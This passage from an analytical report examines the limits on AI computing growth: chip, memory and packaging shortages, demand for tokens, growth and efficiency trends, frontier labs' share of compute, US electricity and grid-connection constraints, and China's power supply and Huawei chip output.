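Logic dies soon ran short too. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026), IFP judged logic dies, memory and packaging all severely oversubscribed for the year. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity, and some customers reportedly offered double the usual price. All three memory makers had sold their capacity through 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand. Nvidia alone had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS packaging wafers for 2026, more than Epoch AI's estimate of total world supply in 2025.

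Logic became scarce partly because AI chips moved to a newer process. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process, but its new Rubin chips and the latest designs from Google and Amazon use 3-nanometre wafers, which Apple and Qualcomm also want for phones. IFP cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with the 12 per cent for 2025, which covers 3- to 5-nanometre wafers together. AI's growing share leaves much less output to divert from other chips. If AI chips took all of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, they would gain about two-thirds more wafers in 2026 but only a sixth more in 2027.

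Memory makers can also divert capacity to HBM, which is made of stacked memory dies like those in ordinary computers. According to IFP, Nvidia reportedly cancelled all new gaming chips for 2026 because of a memory shortage, and planned to cut production of some existing ones by up to 30 to 40 per cent.

The shortages continued through the summer. In July Wei described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*) and said that the gap in advanced logic capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, 2026, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況*). In September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were still in short supply.

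These statements need to be discounted like other claims by executives, and customers who expect to get only part of an order may ask for more than they need. The estimate of threefold excess demand for wafers is therefore probably too high. Prices are better evidence. IFP found that the typical hourly rent for an Nvidia H200 rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, although rents for older chips usually fall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that rental prices had risen by about another 30 per cent by May 2026. TSMC was also considering raising its packaging prices by 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

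When all three parts are scarce at once, making more of one adds little to chip supply unless the others grow too. IFP therefore treats total supply in 2026 as almost fixed. That is reasonable for the world within a single year, but an individual designer can still grow quickly if suppliers give it a larger allocation or it switches to better chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

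### Demand for AI output

Companies use much of this hardware to run finished models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared how fast this capacity and the demand for it are growing. It estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At each step of generating text, a rack of 72 chips must read 500 gigabytes of model weights from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. One reading can serve hundreds of users at once. But the rack must also read stored data about each user's earlier text, so a long document or the working history of an AI agent takes up much more of its capacity.

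Epoch AI found that the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. It estimated demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Demand may already exceed supply if requests are long, but supply is at least five times demand if they are short. Demand is growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, so a fivefold margin would disappear in about eighteen months.

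The demand figures are rough. Epoch AI based them partly on how many tokens Google processes and partly on the assumption that programmers everywhere might use AI as heavily as staff at Meta and Apple. If supply falls short, higher prices will push some users towards smaller models. Capacity for long agentic tasks has since grown faster than expected, because newer chips have improved in memory and communication as well as arithmetic. It grew by 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. This is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

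### How soon manufacturers can add capacity

Packaging is the quickest of the three to expand. The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to expand packaging from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. Customers are also turning to other packaging companies, such as Intel and Amkor.

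The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes longer to expand. Samsung plans to raise its HBM capacity by nearly half by the end of 2026, but it has about a fifth of the market, so this would add about a tenth to world supply. SK Hynix and Micron are building new factories, but IFP does not expect them to reach mass production before 2027.

Logic chip production is the slowest to expand. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a factory takes two years and building a new leading-edge one takes four to five. Fortune (2026) notes that a factory may cost tens of billions of dollars and that chipmakers expand cautiously because they would bear the loss if demand collapsed. TSMC has nevertheless begun an expansion that *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) calls unprecedented.

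Longport reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks the main obstacle in 2026 and 2027 is a shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers install their machines. He expects manufacturing equipment to become the limit later. If he is right, faster delivery of lithography machines would add few chips now, because chipmakers would have nowhere to install the machines. Their shadow price would be close to zero now and would rise as clean rooms open. Patel's expectation about equipment fits the Europe 2031 forecast, in which EUV lithography machines are the limit.

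Packaging and logic limit supply over different periods. Chipmakers could not divert much packaging capacity from other products in 2025, but they can add capacity within a year or two. They can divert logic wafers from phones immediately, but once AI uses nearly all of those wafers, more supply depends on factories that take years to build. Forecasters should focus mainly on packaging and memory for 2027, and on clean rooms and lithography for 2031.

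TSMC's plans give a rough estimate of future growth. Its packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold in 2025 and should do so again in 2026. The total computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so each unit of packaging has carried about a third more computing power every year. If that continues and packaging capacity doubles over the two years after 2026, the total computing power of new chips would grow about 1.9-fold a year. Growth could be faster if other companies add packaging capacity, or slower if memory or wafers run short.

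### Growth in computing power and efficiency

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100e, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks new sales instead of the total. New sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

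Threefold growth in the stock of chips is compatible with 2.5-fold growth in sales. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, sales that year were about 13 million. Sales 2.5 times as large would add 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to about 53 million, 2.7 times the previous total. Epoch AI's latest figure for annual growth in capacity is similar, at 2.6 times. Threefold growth fits 2025 but is too high for later years, because the stock's growth rate falls towards that of sales. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips enter the sales figures.

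Energy efficiency determines how much electricity this stock needs. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled every two years. Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 still gives 40 per cent a year, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 per cent. The server specifications that Epoch AI uses to estimate developers' computing power point to about 37 per cent a year. Servers with Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, draw about 2.6 kW per H100e, compared with 1.3 kW for the H100 of 2022 and 0.7 kW for the Blackwell generation of 2024.

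*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which covers Nvidia chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, implies faster progress. Arithmetic speed doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years at the two most relevant levels of precision, while power per chip doubled every 15 years, so efficiency rose by 45 to 55 per cent a year. But power has risen much faster lately. A Blackwell chip and its share of the server draw more than twice as much power as an A100 did four years earlier. For forecasts of annual efficiency growth, 40 per cent is a reasonable central figure and 30 per cent a cautious one.

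The estimate for computing power per dollar has changed more. Epoch AI long put the improvement at about 30 per cent a year, but now finds 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. The two figures measure different things: the newer one covers only the chips that companies bought, weighted by spending, while an older Epoch AI series includes the rest of the server. The newer data also span only three years and one major change of chip generation. Computing power per dollar grew by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. For a forecast of five years or more, 30 per cent is the safer assumption, with 49 per cent as a faster case.

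| Quantity | Usual figure (growth per year) | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of computing power | 3-fold (2025) | 2.6-fold |
| Computing power of new chips sold | 2.5-fold (since 2024) | 2.5-fold, perhaps slowing |
| Computing power per watt | 40 per cent | 29 to 40 per cent |
| Computing power per dollar | 30 per cent | 49 per cent since 2023, for chips alone |

The higher estimate, that computing power per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, fits recent sales well. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital expenditure by about 70 per cent a year, which at that rate would buy about 2.5 times as much computing power each year (1.7 × 1.49). At the older estimate of 30 per cent, the same spending would buy only 2.2 times as much.

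### How one lab can outgrow the world

The leading developers can grow faster than these totals because they began with a modest share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five frontier labs used at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Computing power in use (million H100e) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
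| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100e. Not all of the 20 million sold by then was running, because installation takes time. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation and the labs used 38 per cent. If it takes six months, about 12 million were in operation and the labs' share rises to 51 per cent, although the estimates of their use would probably fall a little too. The labs therefore probably used less than half of the total in operation. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

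OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. A lab can add capacity even if world chip production doesn't increase, by renting chips that another company already has. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips.

Epoch AI illustrates how long this can last with two labs that together hold 20 per cent of the world's computing power. If they grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold, their share rises by a third every year:

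*share after n years = 20% × (4/3)ⁿ*

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five years. The result depends heavily on the world's growth rate, which has already fallen below three.

| Years from start | Labs' share if the world grows 3-fold a year | Labs' share if the world grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
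| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100%, so impossible |
| 5 | 84% | Over 100%, so impossible |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had slightly less than 20 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If the world supply grew 2.5-fold a year and the two companies kept growing at their current pace, they would need every AI chip in the world by the second half of 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, since other companies also want chips and can pay for them. So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

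The worldwide limit on chips is likely to matter more for the most advanced models towards the end of the decade than it does now. A forecast that extends the leading labs' recent growth beyond about 2028 has to assume that world chip production will speed up. Epoch AI calculates that, once the labs can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If spending stayed flat, the labs would still gain computing power each year, but much more slowly.

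## Does electricity limit AI in the United States?

The United States has between half and two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so a shortage of electricity there could leave many new chips idle. Experts disagree about whether such a shortage exists. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing power. OpenAI, which wants the government to speed up power projects, funded the paper. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* also ranks power above chips as a constraint, but contains little data about the grid. Anthropic warned in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the energy system was not equipped for such rapid growth.

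In a December 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In late 2025 Epoch AI also described power as "a key constraint" for AI data centres. Both statements can be true, because a shortage can determine where and how companies build without much reducing the total they build.

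### Capacity on paper and at peak demand

Developers plan to add more generating capacity in 2026 than in any earlier year. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports 53 GW added in 2025 and 86 GW planned for 2026. These figures are nameplate capacity, the maximum a plant can produce, but data centres run day and night, including on winter evenings when solar panels produce nothing.

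Grid operators therefore also estimate effective capacity, the output they can count on when demand is highest. PJM runs the largest American grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. According to CSIS, PJM counts nuclear plants at 95 per cent of nameplate capacity, coal at 84, gas at 78, onshore wind at 34 and solar at 13. The table applies those ratings to the 2026 plans, which PV Tech, a solar industry publication, breaks down by source. The battery rating is an assumption.

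| Source | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Share counted at peak | Effective capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 13% | 5.6 |
| Batteries | 24.3 | 50% (assumed) | 12.2 |
| Wind | 11.8 | 34% | 4.0 |
| Natural gas | 6.3 | 78% | 4.9 |
| Total | 85.8 | | 26.7 |

On this estimate, the record 86 GW would supply about 27 GW at peak demand, before subtracting the plants that close. The calculation is rough, since other grids have different weather and peak hours, but CSIS found the same pattern over a longer period. American nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW, while effective capacity stagnated or fell because wind and solar replaced coal. This caused few problems while demand was flat. CSIS concludes that the country now has practically no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of effective supply in the same region.

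Comparisons of growth rates can make the problem look worse than it is, because data centres use only a small share of the grid's power. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an estimate from the insurance broker Howden that data centres' demand for power is growing by 19 per cent a year and the grid by 2 per cent. American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, according to *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, and the whole country uses roughly 4,000. At those rates, data centres would need another 35 TWh in the first year and the grid would supply another 80. The data centres' annual increase would overtake the grid's after about five years. In practice it would happen sooner, because factories and electric cars also need power and AI is growing much faster than data centres as a whole.

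### Connections, equipment and permission

A new power plant or data centre has to wait for a grid connection, which often takes longer than construction. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the process. The grid operator first simulates peak demand with the new project attached, then estimates what upgrades the grid would need and their cost. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator plans the physical connection and quotes a price for it. They then sign an agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. The median power plant waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, compared with less than 20 months in 2005.

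Because a place in the queue costs little, developers submit speculative requests and often ask to connect the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies for projects further back in the queue. One repeated study raised a wind farm's share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened.

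Grid connection queues are poor evidence of future demand. Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that large customers had asked ERCOT, the main Texas grid, for about 226 GW, up from 63 GW a year earlier. Data centres made 73 per cent of the requests. If they account for the same share of the capacity, they asked for about 165 GW, almost twice ERCOT's record demand and more than five times what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Mytton writes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an announced data centre is a claim on power, land, equipment and political permission, but does not yet consume electricity.

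Prices are better evidence, since someone has to pay them. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand is high. Works in Progress reports that the cost of these auctions rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, and that in 2025 PJM could not buy enough future capacity to meet projected demand. Judged by price, effective capacity is scarce in PJM, but much of this scarcity comes from the queue to connect to the grid. If 30 per cent of the renewable projects that had waited for years had been running, the auction would have cost 63 per cent less.

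Different rules can shorten the wait, as they have in Texas. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, connects new plants before grid upgrades are complete, provided that the plants switch off when the lines are full. Other grids offer similar terms, but developers of 87 per cent of the capacity requested choose to wait for a firm connection, which entitles them to capacity payments.

Equipment shortages cause separate delays. CSIS found that gas turbine makers had orders extending past 2028, so a plant that ordered a turbine in 2025 was unlikely to open before 2030, even though construction can take as little as a year. According to *Out of Thin Air*, an essay on energy policy, transmission lines and transformers are also in very short supply, and these shortages are unlikely to end within the next few years.

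The University of Houston reports that utilities also increasingly require big cloud companies to bring their own power plants or firm supply contracts before they can connect. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had rejected a plan for a direct connection to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but in December 2025 AP News (2025) reported that federal authorities had opened the way for data centres to plug directly into power plants. Connecting to an existing plant this way saves a data centre years of waiting but adds no electricity. CSIS compares the effect on other customers to the plant suddenly closing.

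Voters may be a larger obstacle than regulators. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the November 2026 midterm elections put 191 GW of planned data centres at new risk, much of it in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Developers would never have built much of that capacity anyway. But they can connect to the grid fastest in Texas, and new restrictions there would do more harm than in a state where few companies build.

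### How much power AI needs

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the rated power of each chip model by the number sold, which gives about 12 GW for the chips alone, then multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The chip-only figure is close to the lower estimate of just over 10 GW. These figures assume every chip runs at full power, so actual consumption is lower.

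The largest sites are growing even faster than the total. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. The record computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. This implies that computing power per watt has risen by about 43 per cent a year, close to the usual estimate of 40 per cent for chips.

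Chip sales give a rough forecast of how much power AI will need. If manufacturers sell about 33 million H100e in 2026 and each needs 0.7 kW in a server, plus a fifth more for cooling and losses, the new chips will need 28 GW. If the computing power sold then grows 1.9-fold a year, as plans for chip packaging suggest, and efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the power needed by each year's new chips will grow by about 36 per cent a year. The table assumes that companies install every chip and retire none.

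| End of year | World (GW) | United States with half (GW) | United States with two-thirds (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 2026 | 58 | 29 | 39 |
| 2027 | 95 | 48 | 64 |
| 2028 | 146 | 73 | 98 |
| 2030 | 310 | 155 | 207 |

American AI would pass 50 GW around the end of 2027, so Anthropic's estimate was about right. Other forecasts now look low. Works in Progress cites a projection of 100 GW worldwide in 2030, which this trend would exceed in early 2028. CSIS reported that developers could open more than 80 GW of American data centres by 2030, for AI and other computing, and that these could use over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW would use only 700 TWh even at full power all year.

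Power planners have also raised their forecasts. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that expected five-year growth in peak US demand from all users rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. The Department of Energy found projections of 35 to 108 GW of additional data centre demand by 2030, according to the America First Policy Institute. Even the top of that range is well below what the chip trend implies, so power companies that plan for it would build too little if that trend continues.

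### Can companies buy power sooner?

Power generation costs much less than the chips it supplies. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean (2025), puts generation at about 7 per cent of a data centre's cost and chips at 60 to 70 per cent. The chips for 1 GW cost about $30 billion, so the whole site costs $43 billion to $50 billion and its power plant $3 billion to $3.5 billion. If the chips lose all their value in three years, each month they sit idle wastes more than $800 million. A company could therefore pay twice the normal price for generation and still save money if the site opened four or five months earlier as a result. A company that knows about a delay in advance can order its chips later, but it still loses the revenue the site would have earned.

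This shows that companies can afford expensive power, but they may still be unable to get it. Whether electricity limits AI depends on how much the supply would grow if companies paid more, and how soon.

The supply of gas turbines is the strongest reason to think electricity could limit AI in the United States. Patel and Dean calculated that the three largest manufacturers expected to sell about 100 GW of turbines over five years for $100 billion, while investing only about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of that investment. Manufacturers have good reason to be cautious about expanding, because they expanded for an earlier boom, in which American developers built over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. AI companies could remove this risk by guaranteeing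 orders, but a new turbine factory would still take time to build.

Many companies generate power on site instead of waiting for grid power. The best-documented case is xAI's data centre in Memphis, which opened in 2024 with a grid connection of reportedly only 8 MW. At 1.4 kW per H100e, that would run fewer than 6,000 of the 100,000 H100e that the site had by September 2024. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines, enough for about 300,000 H100e, even though their power costs more than power from a large grid-connected plant.

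Other projects are much larger. Latitude Media reports that the campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, has both a grid connection and its own gas plant. A second site in Shackelford County would run entirely off the grid, using up to 1.4 GW of gas generators. The Information describes plans for a gas plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania, that could power up to 4.4 GW of computing. Works in Progress found that 62 per cent of data centres were considering off-grid power, many of them so that they could open sooner.

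On-site power plants avoid the connection queue but often need the same scarce turbines. Smaller engines and fuel cells are easier to get, which is why Latitude Media calls them the technology of choice for companies that go off-grid. *The Rise of AI*, from the think tank National Center for Energy Analytics, argues that manufacturers can make enough gas engines and turbines, and drillers can produce enough gas, to meet AI's needs for the next two to five years. That is more optimistic than turbine makers' order books suggest. Solar power avoids turbines but takes far more land and labour. Patel and Dean estimated that a 1 GW data centre would need 4 to 7 GW of panels, many batteries, about 20,000 acres and 30,000 installers. Fixed panels, which do not follow the sun, might reduce this to 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers.

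Flexible demand could provide more power sooner than any new plant. Operators build grids to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year, so much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42 per cent of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the year. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study that found room for another 76 GW if data centres cut their use for 0.25 per cent of the time, about 22 hours a year. This only appears to contradict CSIS, because a grid can have no spare capacity at the peak and plenty at other times.

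A data centre would lose almost nothing by giving up 22 hours of computing a year, but this is hard to arrange. Grid operators must trust that data centres will cut their use on demand, and the spare capacity is not necessarily where companies want to build. Companies could pause training runs or move some work to other regions, but the Energy Secretary's advisory board, cited by eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, found that reliability would still require new plants. Batteries could also help. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power use of AI servers can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second. Many sites will need batteries to smooth these swings, and could also use them during short peaks in grid demand.

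Keeping old power plants open can provide some capacity immediately. RAND (2025) estimates that delaying half of the scheduled closures would keep 22 GW available, with some harm to the environment and health. CSIS explains that utilities must replace a closed coal plant's capacity before they serve new customers. Keeping the plant open lets new plants supply data centres instead. But 70 per cent of coal capacity is at least 40 years old, and more intensive use wears plants out sooner.

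### Idle chips and late openings

Chips sitting idle for lack of electricity would be the clearest sign of a power shortage. CSIS wrote in 2025 that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already had. Late that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in because he had no "warm shells", according to a quotation on the company blog OrbDoc. A warm shell is a finished building with power and cooling, so Microsoft may have lacked buildings as well as electricity. Neither source gives the number of idle chips.

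Orders for new chips suggest that idle chips were not a large and lasting problem. If a substantial share of American chips had stayed in warehouses, their owners would have had little reason to buy more at full price. But demand for chips, memory and packaging exceeded supply throughout 2026. Buyers order months ahead and might tolerate a short delay, so some companies could still have had a temporary surplus. Rising rents for chips are weaker evidence, because a customer who rents a chip also pays for its building and electricity, and a shortage of any of these would raise the rent.

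Evidence from construction records is mixed. Epoch AI tracks large American sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, and it reported that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build (Epoch AI, 2025). That is much shorter than the typical wait for a grid connection, which suggests that the fastest builders have found ways around the queue. Stargate is slower: in April 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.3 GW in operation at Abilene, out of a planned 1.2 GW, and six other American sites under construction. Nearly all of the project's planned capacity, which should exceed 9 GW by 2029, has yet to open.

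*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that up to half of the year's planned capacity could be late. If half of the American share of 2026's new chips were still unused at the end of the year, that would be 8 to 11 million H100 equivalents, or 16 to 21 per cent of the world's stock. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the loss would equal two to three months of growth. This estimate overstates the effect of power, because late chips, buildings and permits also delay data centres.

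Builders' choice of location is stronger evidence that connected power is scarce. Some have moved to states such as Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no large data centres before, and CSIS expected capacity to more than double in 29 states. Northern Virginia continues to grow despite waits of up to seven years for power, because many customers need fast connections to its internet networks. Small projects also have an advantage because, as Patel and Dean note, a 100 MW site can use spare capacity on a local grid, whereas no local grid has 1 GW to spare. The largest campuses have nevertheless kept growing, since companies with enough money can build their own supply.

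### Single sites, the next two years and 2030

Electricity is often the binding constraint on a single large site. A developer that wants 1 GW in Northern Virginia can have the chips, money and land and still wait years for a grid connection. But the developer can build elsewhere or generate its own power, so a shortage at one site does not mean that electricity limits AI across the country. A shortage at one site need not limit the largest training runs either. In October 2025, Epoch AI described how a company could spread a 10 GW training run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, which suggests that they can still find enough power in one place.

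Over the next two years, electricity will probably delay American AI without setting its overall pace. In the forecast above, the United States needs another 44 to 59 GW for AI in 2027 and 2028. If developers repeat their 2026 plans in both years, they will add about 54 GW of effective capacity. AI would need nearly all of this, leaving too little for other customers. On-site generation, delayed plant closures and a modest part of the 76 GW from flexible demand could cover the shortfall. Chipmakers have fewer ways to increase supply in that time. Forecasters should therefore treat chips as the main limit through 2028 and allow for power shortages to cause a few months' delay. The delay could be longer if several states restrict data centres at once.

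The balance could change by 2030. On the same trend, American AI would need another 41 to 55 GW in each of 2029 and 2030, which is 1.5 to 2 times the effective capacity planned for all users in 2026. S&P Global expects American grid consumption to rise by only 17 per cent between 2025 and 2030. That is about 680 TWh a year, or an average of 78 GW, for all users. AI alone would need 140 to 187 GW of additional capacity. Even if its data centres used only two-thirds of that on average, they would consume more than the entire increase S&P Global expects.

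Nuclear power will contribute little by then. CSIS counted about 2.2 GW of reactors that could restart and 3 GW of possible upgrades to existing ones, and expected new designs to matter only from the mid-2030s. Gas could provide much more. The EIA listed nearly 30 GW of new gas plants due by 2030, and a broader S&P survey found that more than 70 GW was possible. Flexible demand would help less than before, because the trend would use up the full 76 GW by about the end of 2028. Patel and Dean reach a similar conclusion for their more bullish scenarios.

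A shortage of chips or money may also slow AI's growth. The trend requires chipmakers to keep nearly doubling their output of computing power every year. It also requires about 94 GW of new data centres worldwide in 2030, which would cost nearly $3 trillion at Patel and Dean's estimate of $2 trillion for 66 GW. Electricity is the most likely limit on American AI in 2030 if chips and money keep up, but the United States could probably supply enough power if chip production grows much more slowly. Developers will have to order much of the equipment for 2030 by about 2027, before they know which will happen.

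## What limits AI in China?

China can power far more AI chips than it has. Its companies cannot freely buy the best foreign chips, and Chinese factories do not yet make enough to replace them. China therefore resembles Country B in the earlier example, which had plenty of electricity and too few chips. The main difference is that Chinese companies also rent a large amount of computing power abroad, which American rules can cut off.

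### New power plants and western data centres

China had 3,350 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2024, up 14.6 per cent from a year earlier (Xinhua, *China's installed power generation capacity up 14.6 pct in 2024*, 2025), and 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, up a further 16.1 per cent (Xinhua, *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity*, 2026). Both reports use figures from China's National Energy Administration. These growth rates imply the net additions in the table, which are nine to ten times the American ones.

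| New capacity (GW) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China, all sources | 427 | 540 |
| China, solar | 277 | 315 |
| China, wind | 79 | 119 |
| United States, all sources | 49 | 53 |

The solar figure for 2024 is from EIA's *China's solar capacity installations grew rapidly in 2024* (2025), and the solar and wind figures for 2025 are from pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Other published totals differ because they count different things. *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026) reports a 2025 total of 550 GW from the China Electricity Council, an industry body. That total probably does not subtract plants that closed.

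As in the United States, China cannot rely on much of its new capacity when demand peaks. Wind and solar made up 47.3 per cent of China's capacity in 2025 but produced only 22 per cent of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (廖, 2026) reports that the council expects China to add over 400 GW in 2026, but only about 100 GW of effective capacity. The comparable American estimate was 27 GW, so China's lead is closer to four to one than ten to one. The council also expects peak demand to grow by about 100 GW. Some provinces in the south-west, centre and east will be short of power during summer peaks, though imports from other provinces should cover nearly all of the shortage.

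China is therefore not building up a huge surplus at peak times, but AI needs so little of the country's electricity that this hardly matters yet. National consumption reached 10,368 TWh in 2025, up 5 per cent, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase, about 490 TWh, was more than two and a half times what all American data centres used in 2024. China also keeps building plants that can run at any hour. Thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, grew by 6 per cent in 2025 to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), an increase of roughly 85 GW.

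Much of China's cheapest power is far from the big coastal cities. In 2022 the central government approved eight national computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. The programme encourages companies to store and process data from the east in regions with cheaper electricity and more land.

Distance, the best-known problem with this programme, matters less for AI than for most computing. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds to each exchange. That is too slow for financial trading, but a chatbot user would not notice it, and a training run can stay entirely in the west. More seriously, local governments built some data centres before finding customers for them. Others have small numbers of chips from different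 makers, which are hard to combine for one large training run. Wind and solar plants in the west also need backup from coal, storage or long power lines to run a data centre all night.

China can also send the electricity east. 丁 and colleagues report that lines between regions carried 998 TWh in 2025, almost a tenth of national consumption, and that Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and three other provinces each exported more than 100 TWh net. A coastal company that cannot find power locally therefore has two ways to deal with the shortage, but neither helps it get chips.

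### Where Huawei gets its memory

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, increasingly produces the logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is beginning to produce HBM. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The table converts those chips to H100e, counting an Ascend 950 as about 0.5 and the older 910C as almost 0.8.

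| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| HBM from the foreign stockpile | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

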